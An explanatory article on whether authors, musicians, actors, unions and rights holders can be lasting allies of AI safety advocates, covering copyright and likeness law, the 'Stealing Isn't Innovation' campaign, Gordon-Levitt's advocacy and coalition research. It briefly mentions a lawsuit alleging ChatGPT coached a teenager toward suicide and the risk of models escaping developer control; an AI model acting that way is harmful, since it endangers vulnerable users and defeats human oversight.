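# Creative industries and rights holders as allies of AI safety advocates

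## Who the creators, rights holders and AI safety advocates are

Generative AI systems, which produce text, images, music or video on request, reached a wide public in 2022. Since then, two movements have pressed governments to restrain the companies that build them. One consists of creators, who make or perform works (such as authors, musicians, actors and journalists), and rights holders, who own the copyright in works (often publishers, record labels, studios or news companies). They object mainly that developers copied their works without permission or payment. The other consists of AI safety advocates, people and organisations whose main aim is to prevent large-scale or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, such as mass death or humans losing control of AI systems. The two movements have at times backed the same bills, but people in both disagree about whether those who mobilised over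 copyright make lasting partners for preventing catastrophe.

In the Los Angeles Times' *To defeat the AI oligarchs, follow the artists* (2026), the thriller writer Andrea Bartz argues that nobody demands regulation better than artists, because they know how to tell a story. Bartz led the class action over pirated books that the developer Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, a sum that the plaintiffs' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser (2025) called historic. In September 2026 she watched the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt tell a ballroom full of technology people to vote out any representative without a strong position on AI regulation. She doesn't say what the regulation should contain. Her complaints mostly concern stolen work and lost livelihoods, and a law that fixed both might not reduce the risk of catastrophe.

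Supporters of an alliance expect people who already distrust AI companies to back stronger controls on them, and think safety advocates, who are few, need more people on their side. Doubters answer that a developer can settle a copyright complaint with money. Some AI safety advocates also worry that limits on training data would affect harmless and dangerous models alike, and might cut researchers off from data that helps make AI safer.

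### How a model learns from works, and what the law protects

Training data is the text, images, audio and video from which a model learns. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025) describes a neural network as a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. The function 2x + 5, for example, has two adjustable numbers, 2 and 5, and changing them to 4 and 7 changes its outputs. A modern network has billions of these numbers, called weights. They start out random, so an untrained network produces nonsense. The developer gives the network an example, measures how far its output is from the expected one, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the result, and repeats. For a language model, the expected output is usually the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage that somebody wrote. The finished weights hold patterns from the whole collection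 and, where the network has memorised them, some passages nearly word for word.

The developer must copy the works to do any of this. Copyright gives the owner control over copying, and the owner may be the author, the author's employer or a company that bought the rights. In the United States, the fair use doctrine permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. When judging purpose, they consider above all whether the copying is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose.

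The outcome of that weighing is still unsettled for AI training. The Copyright Office said it depends on the facts of each case, as the legal news service Mondaq explains in *U.S. Government Backs Fair Use For AI Training In OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. But on 1 September 2026, the Trump administration told a New York court that training generally is fair use. Its brief is only advisory, and the first two judges to consider the issue diverged in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US government backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case*. Matthew Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, counts 142 such lawsuits in the United States; he is co-counsel for the plaintiffs in eight of them. Other countries debate statutory exceptions. Australia considered one for AI training, and creators and media companies there opposed it.

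A likeness right is the right to control the use of one's own voice and appearance. Copyright doesn't cover a voice or a face, though it may cover a film that captures both, as Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Copyright Office Calls for Congressional Action on Digital Replicas* points out. In the United States, protection comes largely from state law on the "right of publicity", which covers commercial uses of a person's identity. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *U.S. Copyright Office Issues "Digital Replica" Report*, notes that this right varies considerably between states and sometimes doesn't cover noncommercial uses. People can therefore be left unprotected against digital replicas, which are computer-generated imitations of a real person's voice or appearance. The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright Office Releases Part 1 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2024), urged Congress to pass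 a federal law that would protect everyone, famous or not. The proposed NO FAKES Act would be such a law.

The distinction affects who gets paid. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who heads the US performers' union SAG-AFTRA, told senators after the union's 2023 strike that its members typically do not own the copyright in the films and music they appear in. If a developer licenses a film for training, the fee goes to the studio, and the actors get only the share their contracts provide. If the developer wants a new performance from an actor's digital double, a likeness right lets the actor refuse.

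Creators often sum up their demands as "consent, credit and compensation". Consent means that the developer obtains permission before it uses a work or a likeness, but groups differ on how this should work. Crabtree-Ireland asked for an opt-in system, which requires such permission. Australia's media and entertainment union asked a Senate committee in July 2024 for a right to opt out, which lets developers use a work unless its creator objects, as Global Voices (2026) reports. Credit means naming the people whose work was used, which developers can do only if they keep records of their training data. Compensation means payment, through either a licensing deal (a contract that lets a developer use works in return for money, services or shares) or a scheme set by law. Meeting all these demands would not prevent a developer from releasing a model that helps somebody build a weapon.

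### Five groups inside "the creative industries"

Individual creators are the hardest to speak for. A journalist interviewed nine actors, directors and other creators for Understanding AI's *An AI "tsunami" is coming for Hollywood*, and repeatedly heard that AI companies steal work, that AI will take jobs, and that its products are bad art. Different training practices could resolve the complaint about theft. One independent director already felt comfortable with Adobe's tools because Adobe pays royalties on the stock images it trains on. Licensing would not resolve the other complaints, and one actress called AI "an issue for humans, not just actors". Nine interviews are too few to show how common either attitude is, but they do show that licensing would satisfy some creators and do little to satisfy others.

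Unions deal first with employers. SAG-AFTRA has more than 160,000 members, the Writers Guild represents American screenwriters, and Equity represents British performers. SAG-AFTRA's four-month strike was against studios and streaming companies, the kind of company the Motion Picture Association represents in Washington. The union won rules on consent and pay for digital replicas, but only for film, television and streaming. Crabtree-Ireland gave that limit as his reason for seeking a federal law.

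Copyright owners and their trade bodies have a commercial interest in selling or licensing their work. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) represents record labels, some of which sued the makers of AI music generators and now license music to them. Udio has signed licensing deals with Universal, Warner and Merlin, and Suno has signed one with Warner, according to RouteNote's *Hundreds of US creators back "Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign against AI firms*. News companies have lost advertising income since Google began to answer searches with AI summaries. A New York Times spokesman said AI companies "simply need to pay fairly", according to Boston 25 News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*.

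Cross-sector campaigns bring employers and employees together. The largest US example, the Human Artistry Campaign, began in March 2023 with more than 40 member organisations. RIAA's *Human Artistry Campaign Launches, Announces AI Principles* (2023) lists the members, which include SAG-AFTRA, the Authors Guild, the record labels' and publishers' associations, the union federation AFL-CIO and the players' associations of three American sports leagues. The list includes no AI safety organisations. The members agreed on licensing, consent for the use of voices and likenesses, complete records of training data and no new copyright exemptions for AI. They also wrote that they "embrace" the technology's uses. The composer and former AI executive Ed Newton-Rex started a separate petition against unlicensed training, which had over 31,000 signatories when the British Copyright Council joined.

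Online video creators fit least well. A YouTuber's income depends on a platform whose owner, Google, also trains AI models. Stephen Robles, who reviews Apple products, told Understanding AI that he gets enough from YouTube that he doesn't think much about Google training on his videos. Strong copyright enforcement can also hurt people in his position. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues in *Creators* that automatic filters such as YouTube's Content ID reduce creators' income and audiences. The Creators Coalition on AI, introduced in HITRECORD's *Announcing the Creators' Coalition on AI*, hopes to bring YouTubers and podcasters together with Hollywood.

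| Group | Main demand of AI developers | Source of income | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual creators | Permission and payment before training; for some, no AI substitutes at all | Royalties, fees, commissions, wages | Lawsuits where they own the copyright; public reputation |
| Performers' and writers' unions | Consent and pay for digital replicas; bargaining over AI at work | Members' dues; members live on wages and residuals (payments for reuse) | Strikes, collective contracts, famous members |
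| Owners and trade bodies | Paid licences; no new copyright exceptions | Sales, subscriptions, advertising, licence fees; trade bodies live on company dues | Large catalogues, money for litigation, lobbying |
| Cross-sector campaigns | Licensing, a right to opt out, records of training data | Support from member organisations | Number and fame of signatories; members' own media |
| Online video creators | No common demand; often control of their own likeness | Advertising shares and sponsorship | Large audiences, but little power over the platform |

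### The "Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign

In January 2026 the Human Artistry Campaign began a public drive for its principles, called "Stealing Isn't Innovation". Engadget's *A-List creatives sign up to fight AI* reported that more than 700 people signed, including Scarlett Johansson and the band R.E.M. The Authors Guild thanked Jonathan Franzen, George Saunders and Jodi Picoult for adding their names. Signatories posted a banner of visual static on social media, and news companies ran full-page advertisements.

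Local 802 AFM's *"Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign launches* (2026) reproduces the launch text for New York's musicians. The organisers ask for licensing, copyright enforcement and a right to opt out of training, but not for safety tests, incident reports or slower development. The closest they come to discussing public harm is mentioning misinformation and deepfakes. Their main warning to Washington is about "model collapse", a loss of quality that can occur when models train on other models' output. They argue that American developers need fresh human work if the country is to keep its "AI superiority". In the declaration, quoted by Complete Music Update (2026), the signatories say that "it is possible to have it all", meaning both advanced, rapidly developing AI and respect for creators' rights. AI safety advocates who want the most capable systems built slowly, or not at all, could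 not agree to that statement.

Some of this may be tactical. The organisers were lobbying a government that treats AI dominance as a national goal, and signatories remained free to speak about other issues. PetaPixel's *Hollywood Stars and Visual Artists Kickstart Anti-AI Campaign* lists Gordon-Levitt among the signatories, and eight months later he was in the ballroom calling for strong regulation.

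The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, and Public Knowledge, a consumer group, dismissed the campaign as "simple slogans posing as policy". A defender replied in IPWatchdog's *A Response to Opposition of the 'Stealing Isn't Innovation' Campaign* (2026) that workable ways to license independent artists' work in bulk already exist, but can't start while developers insist on using the work without paying.

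### What AI safety advocates ask for

AI safety organisations rely mostly on donations, and their influence comes from technical expertise and from insiders who speak out. They have no catalogue to license and cannot call a strike. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning in September 2026, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune (2026). Safety advocates rarely get that much attention, which is one reason they seek support from people who regularly do.

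The laws AI safety advocates seek vary widely in severity. The milder ones are safety disclosure laws, which would require frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) to publish or report their risk assessments, safety plans and incidents. Stronger proposals add outside testing, protection for whistleblowers or liability for disasters. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was one of these. Some advocates want governments to stop frontier development altogether. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon's warning by promising to introduce legislation that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

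The two movements share some vocabulary, which can make them sound closer than they are. In a SAG-AFTRA statement, union leader Crabtree-Ireland called AI tools an "existential threat to our livelihood and art", while AI safety advocates use "existential" for human extinction or something equally final. The meanings sometimes overlap, though. In his remarks to senators, Crabtree-Ireland described AI as an existential threat to "workers, and humans".

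### Degrees of cooperation, and a test of durability

Groups this different can work together loosely or closely. In the loosest form, a union and a safety organisation each lobby for the same bill for their own reasons, and can do so without ever speaking to each other. A joint letter requires them to agree on a text, though usually on nothing else. In a shared organisation, they also pool staff, money or decisions, which makes it harder to leave. The closest form is a mutual commitment, in which each side promises to support a measure that matters mainly to the other, or to refuse a deal that would sacrifice that measure. The Human Artistry Campaign is a shared organisation, but it unites creative groups with one another, and membership doesn't commit any of them to AI safety.

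A close alliance may not last. An alliance is durable if each partner still backs the other's measures after winning its own demands, or when doing so requires a sacrifice. A news company that signs a licensing deal with a developer and then testifies for mandatory safety testing of that developer's models would meet this standard. So would a safety organisation that turned down a federal bill containing the disclosure rules it wanted because the bill also eliminated performers' rights under state law. If two groups support a bill because it contains something for each, that shows only that their interests coincide for now.

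The test is hard to apply to the many creators who have not yet won what they asked for, because nobody can observe what they would do afterwards. In those cases the evidence has to come from what a group has given up, whether money, staff time, political favours or a concession it could have taken.

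## The case for creators as lasting allies of AI safety

Those who expect the alliance to last argue that creators and safety advocates have a common opponent. In their view, the companies that copied books, songs and films to train their models might also build a system nobody can control, and they do both because no law stops them. Both movements therefore want to hold developers liable for harm and make them disclose what they are doing. Creators can also point to injuries that have already happened, and they have large audiences, members, money and politicians in both US parties who will listen, all of which a small technical movement lacks. And since the companies will keep releasing new models, the dispute won't end with one lawsuit.

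Most of these premises are factual, and court records, votes and surveys can confirm or refute them. But they don't provide enough support for the inference that a common opponent gives two groups a lasting common aim.

### The same companies under the same pressures

Joseph Gordon-Levitt has made this case repeatedly. In a *Hollywood Reporter* conversation at the 2026 Sundance film festival, he said that many of the companies building AI models had also run social media. He added that the newer companies use the same business model of hooking people, keeping them and showing them advertisements. He attributes the companies' treatment of both artists and children to the same cause, the pursuit of profit without legal limits.

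Gordon-Levitt doesn't expect companies to restrain themselves. At a conference in December 2025, Fortune reported, he argued that a company that takes the "high road" risks losing to a competitor that doesn't. AI safety advocates say much the same about frontier developers, who may cut safety testing short because a rival could release first. This shared diagnosis is the strongest part of the case for a lasting alliance. Anyone who believes competition led companies to take artists' work already has a reason to support binding safety rules. Gordon-Levitt also dismissed as "storytelling" the industry's appeals to a race against China, which safety advocates constantly face too.

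The companies that concern creators and AI safety advocates overlap only in part, though. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, and both have faced copyright suits over training. But a record label could win everything it wanted from the music generators Suno and Udio without affecting any frontier developer. Gordon-Levitt's account of the business model also fits an advertising company such as Meta better than a developer that earns its money from subscriptions and business customers.

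### Lawsuits now, new laws later

By 2023, some AI safety advocates were arguing that safety donors should pay for creators' lawsuits. They reasoned that new laws might take years, while copyright, privacy and employment laws already existed. Industry lobbyists could also weaken a bill about future risks, but a company that was sued would have to defend itself in court. Their model was the American environmental movement, which had sued one coal plant after another over whatever violations it could find. Creators would sue first, and underpaid data workers, misled consumers and people living near polluting data centres could follow. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser who favours this approach, has offered to advise people on donations "for restricting AI companies".

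The plan was also meant to improve relations with researchers who study AI's present harms. They had sided with artists early, and many of them resented how much money went to preventing hypothetical disasters. Paying for artists' lawsuits with no strings attached might soften that resentment.

Other safety advocates objected that lawsuits are slow, that a lost case can set a harmful precedent, and that suing developers would alienate sympathetic people who work for them. They also pointed out that royalties could satisfy artists without reducing the risk of extinction. Supporters replied that the creators they knew wanted companies to ask permission and would not be satisfied with money alone. Many creators do say this, but a requirement to ask permission restrains a developer only if enough creators refuse, and some will agree if they are paid enough.

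One participant in a discussion of *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* has since used the same view to criticize the safety movement's history. The participant argued that safety-minded people had kept away from the political left and so ended up inside the leading companies as "enablers", and that they would have been warier of the commercial motive if they had belonged to a broader opposition. On this argument, creators are useful partly because most of them have no obligations to the developers, though this is less true of those who have signed licensing deals.

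### Disclosure without a reward for creators

Gordon-Levitt's support for a Utah bill, HB 286, is evidence that a creator may want disclosure for reasons other than copyright. He appeared before a state legislative committee on 27 January 2026, according to The Independent's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt blasts 'amoral' AI companies as a danger to children*. The bill would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans, publish summaries of their risk assessments and report safety incidents to a state office. It would also have protected whistleblowers and prohibited false statements about risk, according to The Daily Dot's *This is what we want*. AI safety advocates seek nearly all of these measures, none of which would pay artists or require anyone's consent to training.

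Gordon-Levitt told the committee that he had come as a father, and the committee voted unanimously to advance the bill. His testimony is some evidence that creators could be lasting allies, because he used his time and reputation to support a measure that brought his profession no direct gain, much as other Hollywood figures had done for California's SB 1047. But he made that decision on his own, and it did not commit any union, studio or guild.

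### Injuries that have already happened

AI safety advocates often ask legislators to act on forecasts that experts dispute, whereas authors can name the book that a company copied. Supporters of the alliance argue from such cases that companies that ignored the rules about books will probably ignore other rules unless somebody can punish them. The cases are reasonable evidence of how companies behave, but they reveal little about whether a model is dangerous, because a developer can pirate novels and still build a harmless one.

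Creators are also not the only people with documented injuries. The Daily Dot reports that the committee in Utah voted after Representative Doug Fiefia raised the case of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. A lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT coached him. If lawmakers respond most readily to harm to children, bereaved parents may be stronger allies for AI safety advocates than novelists. Gordon-Levitt seems to have reached a similar conclusion, since he talks to legislators mostly about children.

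### Stories and audiences

Andrea Bartz makes the cultural argument in an October 2026 essay for the Los Angeles Times. She writes that whistleblowers' warnings have left people fearful and paralysed, while technology executives tell them that AI's spread is inevitable. She argues that artists can counter this by helping people imagine a different future, which they will then vote for. She lists novels and films that already do this, and her own forthcoming thriller also deals with AI. She says research shows that stories stay with people longer than statistics and open them to new points of view, but she doesn't name the research. Even people who remember a story may not support a particular bill.

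Bartz describes this work as organised. In September 2026 the philanthropic firm Omidyar Network and the nonprofit Pathos Labs took about 40 authors, filmmakers, YouTubers, labour organisers and others to the Californian coast for three days. The guests discussed where intervention was still possible and held a mock television writers' room to invent a future they would like. Bartz mentions no AI safety organisation among them.

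Gordon-Levitt is the clearest example of what a famous ally could do for AI safety advocates. TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Sounds the Alarm on AI Models* describes a New York Times video in which he told viewers to read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and look up Yoshua Bengio rather than listen to an actor. Russell and Bengio are computer scientists who warn of catastrophic risk. Gordon-Levitt said that since most people won't look into their work themselves, he had done the reading and could serve as "a shortcut".

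It's less certain which issues he can get an audience to care about. On his newsletter, *Joe's Journal*, a short video about child safety and HB 286 drew 9,230 likes, while a long conversation about the Creators Coalition on AI, which he co-founded, drew 248. The difference in length explains some of that gap, but probably not all of it. The less popular post was titled "The AI debate is fracturing the creator community", and such a split would make it harder to recruit creators as a bloc. The actress Natasha Lyonne illustrates the problem. At TIME's 2025 dinner for the industry, she urged technology leaders to rein in AI, after a backlash over her plans to use it in her own film, according to TheWrap's *Natasha Lyonne Calls on Tech Leaders to 'Responsibly Reassess' Regulation*.

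Fame also does little to persuade specialists. At the Fortune conference, the entrepreneur Stephen Messer told Gordon-Levitt that his arguments were falling apart in a room full of AI people. Messer said that privacy rules had destroyed the American facial recognition industry and that China had taken the lead within six months. Gordon-Levitt answered that opponents of regulation pick out bad laws to argue against all laws, and then asked for "a good middle ground". A safety advocate with technical knowledge could have pressed the point further, which is the division of labour that supporters of an alliance have in mind.

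### A hearing in both parties

Gordon-Levitt has found listeners in a Republican state and also criticized a leading Democrat. In October 2025 he called California's governor, Gavin Newsom, "too scared" to sign a bill on chatbots and children, as TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Slams Gavin Newsom as 'Too Scared'* reported. He has also asked Americans to reject any candidate from either party who takes money from the technology industry's political action committees, according to Deseret News (2025).

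Utah shows the limits of such support. Its Republican governor, Spencer Cox, spoke at the same AI summit as Gordon-Levitt in December 2025 and agreed with him about chatbots. Cox said that a company that gives a child a sexualised chatbot becomes the government's business. But KSL's *Actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt shares fears about AI at Utah conference* (2025) reports that he also said the government "should not be regulating the development of AI". AI safety advocates need rules on development most of all, because a dangerous model could escape its developer's control or be stolen before any customer uses it. A celebrity can therefore win a conservative governor's support on children's products without changing his opposition to rules on development.

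### What research finds about diverse lobbying coalitions

*When Diversity Works* (Wiebke Marie Junk, 2019) studied whether unlikely partners lobby better than similar ones. It examined 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It compared coalitions that combined different kinds of interest groups, such as business associations and campaigning charities, with more uniform ones to see how far each got the policy it wanted.

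Junk expected diversity to help a coalition by showing politicians that a proposal has broad support, but also to make cooperation harder, since unlike partners have to work out a common position and may embarrass each other. She argued that which effect is stronger depends on salience, meaning how many groups are lobbying on the issue. When many are, politicians worry more about making a decision that lacks broad support, and the partners have more reason to overcome their differences. As she expected, diverse coalitions did significantly better on salient issues, while on less salient ones greater diversity was associated with less success.

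An alliance between creators and AI safety advocates seems more likely to help with well-known bills than with regulatory details. In 2026, AI regulation as a whole attracts lobbyists of every kind. Far fewer groups follow narrower questions that matter a great deal to safety advocates, such as which models a reporting rule should cover or how quickly a developer must report an incident. On these questions, a record label's support might do more to get advocates meetings than to influence the outcome.

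*Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examined comments on proposed US federal rules, signed between 2004 and 2014 by groups representing women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor. When these groups spoke for their most disadvantaged members, working in a coalition was not by itself associated with more influence, but coalitions with varied member organisations and more money did have more influence. Creative unions and trade bodies could bring both variety and money to a coalition, which supports the claim that safety advocates would gain from working with them.

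These studies compare coalitions that already existed, so they can't rule out that diverse groups gather around proposals that were likely to succeed anyway. Labanino notes that few researchers have systematically examined how coalition-building affects success. Junk measured whether coalitions won on an issue, which leaves open whether the partners would support each other on the next one.

### From a common opponent to a common aim

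Supporters of the alliance sometimes compare it to a campaign against a planned coal plant. Climate campaigners oppose the plant because of its emissions, and local people oppose it because it would spoil their view. Moving the plant would satisfy the locals but do nothing for the climate. Supporters argue that the campaigners should still help the locals, because new sites are hard to find and a long enough delay may end the project. The comparison is good, but the argument works only if satisfying the locals is so expensive that the developer gives up. If an AI developer can afford to pay every author, then, as with moving the plant, the authors could get what they want without AI becoming any safer.

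Gordon-Levitt's statements are mixed evidence on whether creators will be lasting allies of AI safety. At Sundance he said creators should use the new tools, and that his only question was who makes the money. He wanted a system that traces each output to the works behind it and pays their makers continually. Yet in October 2025 he signed a statement against developing superintelligence, alongside the musician Kate Bush and the actor Stephen Fry. In TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls to Stop AI Superintelligence Development*, he asks companies not to build it until they can prove it's safe and the public wants it. At TIME's 2026 dinner he went further, saying AI companies now operate in such a way that "the law should be shutting them down" (Dodds, 2026, *The Law Should Be Shutting Them Down*).

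His reasons for backing a halt still differ from those of most AI safety advocates. In the New York Times video he called the fear of extinction valid but said it was "not the thing that really worries me". He worries about the decline of democracy and empathy, and about companies taking over the whole economy. These concerns are a firmer basis for an alliance than a shared grievance over copyright, because no licensing deal would resolve them. The alliance could still end if a developer offered convincing safeguards for children and democracy but none against loss of control.

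Some safety advocates would offer creators little in return for their support. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for banning superintelligence, advises campaigners not to take a stand against AI art. Its page *Keep the Coalition Large* argues that people who like AI art and people who hate it share an interest in preventing a rogue superintelligence. This approach could produce a very broad coalition, but not a durable alliance as defined here, because an illustrator who joined would support the safety advocates' measure while they stayed neutral on hers.

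Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* emphasizes addressing the concerns people already have, and argues that safety advocates raised the alarm before building a broadly appealing coalition that could turn public anxiety and anger into political action. Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, doubts that such a coalition could follow them for long. He argues that the policies that would reduce the danger change with the technology, so an honest safety movement has to keep changing its demands. Creators' demand, "Pay for what you took," is simple and has stayed the same since 2023. A limit on the computing power used for training, by contrast, may be the right request one year and useless the next, and advocates would have to persuade their allies again each time.

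## The case that rights holders want payment and control rather than safety

Critics of the alliance argue that rights holders object to the unpaid use of their works, not to powerful AI itself. A developer can meet that objection by paying. If a record label signs a licensing deal that pays by use or includes shares in the developer, it earns more as the developer's models spread, and a rule that held back a new model for safety testing would cost the label money. The label would then have a reason to oppose safety rules, which is worse for AI safety advocates than indifference.

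Robert Kyncl, the chief executive of Warner Music Group, talks much as these critics would expect. In a May 2026 interview quoted in *Dream machine* (2026), he said that "AI resistance" was setting the music business back and called AI "an incredible value creation opportunity". He added that labels could not wait as they had 25 years earlier with the file-sharing service Napster. Warner had already licensed its music to Udio and Suno. Kyncl speaks for one company and never claimed to be an ally of AI safety advocates, but Warner is one of the largest owners of recorded music.

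Rights holders' demand for control may have as little to do with safety as their demand for payment. A Tech Policy Press article on copyright describes the NO FAKES Act as mainly a way for the entertainment industry to acquire and exploit rights in people's voices and faces. A studio that obtained such rights could license them to a developer, as it does with films.

These arguments apply less well to creators, who often don't receive the money. The American Federation of Musicians is fighting the labels over income from AI licences, according to The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid*. The union's president, Tino Gagliardi, says labels can't "pocket profits built on the backs of human artistry" while leaving out the musicians who played on the records. A session musician whose label has signed a deal may still be angry at AI companies. But the union's complaint is about who gets paid,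 so a better split of the income could settle it too.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The standard theory of such partnerships comes from *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) by Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. When he reviewed proposed federal rules in the 1970s, he was surprised that companies sometimes feared he would get rid of the costly ones. He compared these companies to bootleggers who sold illegal alcohol in places where the law closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the closing laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because they shut down their legal competitors for a day.

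In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that commercial supporters usually endorse the details of a rule, while moral supporters may care most about the principle behind it. Bootleggers, for example, wanted less competition and had nothing against drink, so they would not have backed a ban on Sunday drinking.

Yandle's main example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power plant, even one burning clean coal, to install scrubbers, costly devices that clean the smoke. Producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States celebrated because their customers could no longer avoid the expense by switching to cleaner western coal. Most environmental groups celebrated too, although Yandle thought some people who wanted clean air had no reason to.

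Another of his cases ended better for the moral side. In the early 1990s, court decisions and regulations closed millions of acres of federal forest to logging to protect the northern spotted owl. Timber prices rose, and Weyerhaeuser, which owned its own forests, earned $86.6 million in one quarter, 81% more than a year before. Environmentalists still got the expanded protection they wanted. A commercial partner's profit is therefore a poor guide to whether a rule works, and AI safety advocates would need to check whether the part of a bill that pays rights holders also reduces danger.

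### How the partners could part over a frontier AI bill

Suppose a proposed state bill would require frontier developers to disclose their training data, test their models for dangerous capabilities before release and report serious incidents. Publishers, record labels and AI safety advocates all endorse it, saying that AI companies must answer to the law.

The drafting committee has to decide which companies the bill covers and what developers must disclose. Safety advocates want it to cover the few developers whose models could cause a catastrophe, and may offer to exempt everyone else to win votes. Record labels want it to cover Suno and Udio, whose music generators are unlikely to endanger lives. Publishers need a list of the titles in the training data that is detailed enough to show whether their own books are on it, while safety advocates would rather have the results of safety tests.

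The two groups also want different kinds of enforcement: rights holders want to be able to sue, while safety advocates want a regulator with engineers who can delay a release. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator would attract many interests that AI threatens, including media companies, universities, lawyers and the healthcare industry. If publishers had helped create the regulator, they would expect it to spend time on their complaints.

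At this point the developers could offer to pay into a licensing fund if the committee made the tests voluntary. A publisher that accepted would get everything it wanted. The developers could instead offer to accept the tests in return for an exemption from copyright claims, and safety advocates would then have to decide whether to abandon the publishers.

Suppose instead that the bill passes in full. Publishers start collecting licence fees, and a year later safety advocates propose an amendment that would let the regulator delay a model's release for six months. In his 1983 article, Yandle noted that new technology can turn a rule's supporters against it. AT&T had a protected telephone monopoly, but computers and satellites created more profitable businesses that the same rules barred it from entering. A record label that now earns money from AI music might likewise regret having helped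 to regulate AI.

The early steps of this sequence resemble events in Europe in March 2025, when officials were drafting a code of practice to tell AI companies how to comply with the EU's AI Act. A coalition of major copyright holders complained that the draft would not make companies respect copyright law. Days earlier, lawmakers who had negotiated the Act had complained that the same draft heavily weakened the tests for risks to society, as Fortune (2025) reported. Both groups wanted a stricter code, but officials could have satisfied either one without the other.

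Licensing makes the objection stronger, because rights holders with a deal do best when the developer prospers, whereas bootleggers do best when legal bars are shut. The model also doesn't cover illustrators or actors who want no AI substitutes at any price. Yandle called regulation of this kind durable because two groups defend the rule, but he did not predict that they would support each other's next proposal.

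### Objections from within AI safety

An alliance with rights holders could harm safety advocates even if the rights holders were sincere. *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* is the most developed argument of this kind. Matthew Barnett posted it on the forum LessWrong in December 2022, the same month that digital artists staged a mass protest against AI images on the portfolio site ArtStation. Barnett, who called such opponents of the technology "neo-luddites", argued that progress in AI depends on computing power, data and better algorithms, and that blocking one of them lets the others continue. He also argued that because the artists didn't share the fear of extinction, their rules would reduce that danger only by coincidence.

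He also feared that a poor rule would be hard to replace with a better one. If Congress allowed training only on works in the public domain, he suggested, talking to a model might feel like talking to someone from 95 years ago, and researchers might lose data they needed to make AI safe. Commenters objected that artists were asking for permission and payment, and that nobody he criticized had proposed such a rule. One asked for a concrete case in which limits on data would hurt safety research more than the development of dangerous systems.

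Barnett allowed for one exception. If very powerful AI were less than five years away, he wrote, helping vaguely friendly groups to pass badly designed rules would be "desperate, but sensible". Much of the disagreement therefore depends on when such AI will arrive, and safety advocates who expect it before 2030 can accept most of his argument and still want the artists' help.

Leicht also raises the worry about political capital, although he applies it to mass movements in general. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, and he thinks they did so partly because the opposition looked genuine. If safety donors had organised that opposition, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed it as manufactured. He also expects opponents to blame expert organisations for the worst behaviour of any movement linked to them. Rights holders could also be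 blamed for the behaviour of safety activists. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly made by an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI, a group that opposes superintelligence. Stop AI condemned violence, but a film studio might still hesitate to appear alongside such a group.

*How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, shows how an opponent might exploit an alliance. The writer disagrees with people who sincerely fear extinction but respects them. The letter accuses an "anti-AI coalition", however, of surveying the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. A safety group that took up copyright only because the issue was popular would fit that accusation. It would also face copyright's critics, some of whom sympathize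 with displaced workers. A Lawfare article favours welfare for people who lose work to automation, but argues that copyright is a poor way to provide it because it helps only selected people and draws on a narrow source of money.

It is harder to identify anyone who argues that the creative industries are too unpopular or too partisan to be useful partners. An unnamed reader commenting at Transformer comes close, warning that AI safety could look like part of a "lefty-activist omnicause" and lose the American right. But the reader was writing about political strategy in general and didn't mention Hollywood or copyright. Unpopularity may be a bigger problem for AI developers. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their opinion of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency.

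The remaining two points also come from unnamed commenters. One argued in 2023 that lawsuits would alienate sympathetic people inside AI companies, but conceded that friendly persuasion alone had failed and wanted public pressure as well. The other, responding to Barnett's post, worried that copyright limits would slow responsible Western projects and leave less responsible ones elsewhere untouched. That commenter didn't mention China, but opponents of regulation often do. They could use the same argument against mandatory safety testing, so safety advocates would still face it if they stopped pushing for copyright limits.

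### Anthropic as supporter and defendant

Anthropic is an example of these difficulties. In September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. That month it also agreed to the $1.5 billion settlement with Bartz and other authors, the largest payout in the history of US copyright cases, according to a New York Times report quoted in Techdirt's *Anthropic's AI Lawsuit Settlement May Not Go Through*. Safety advocates had gained a frontier developer's public support for a safety law, but authors knew that developer as the company that had taken their books.

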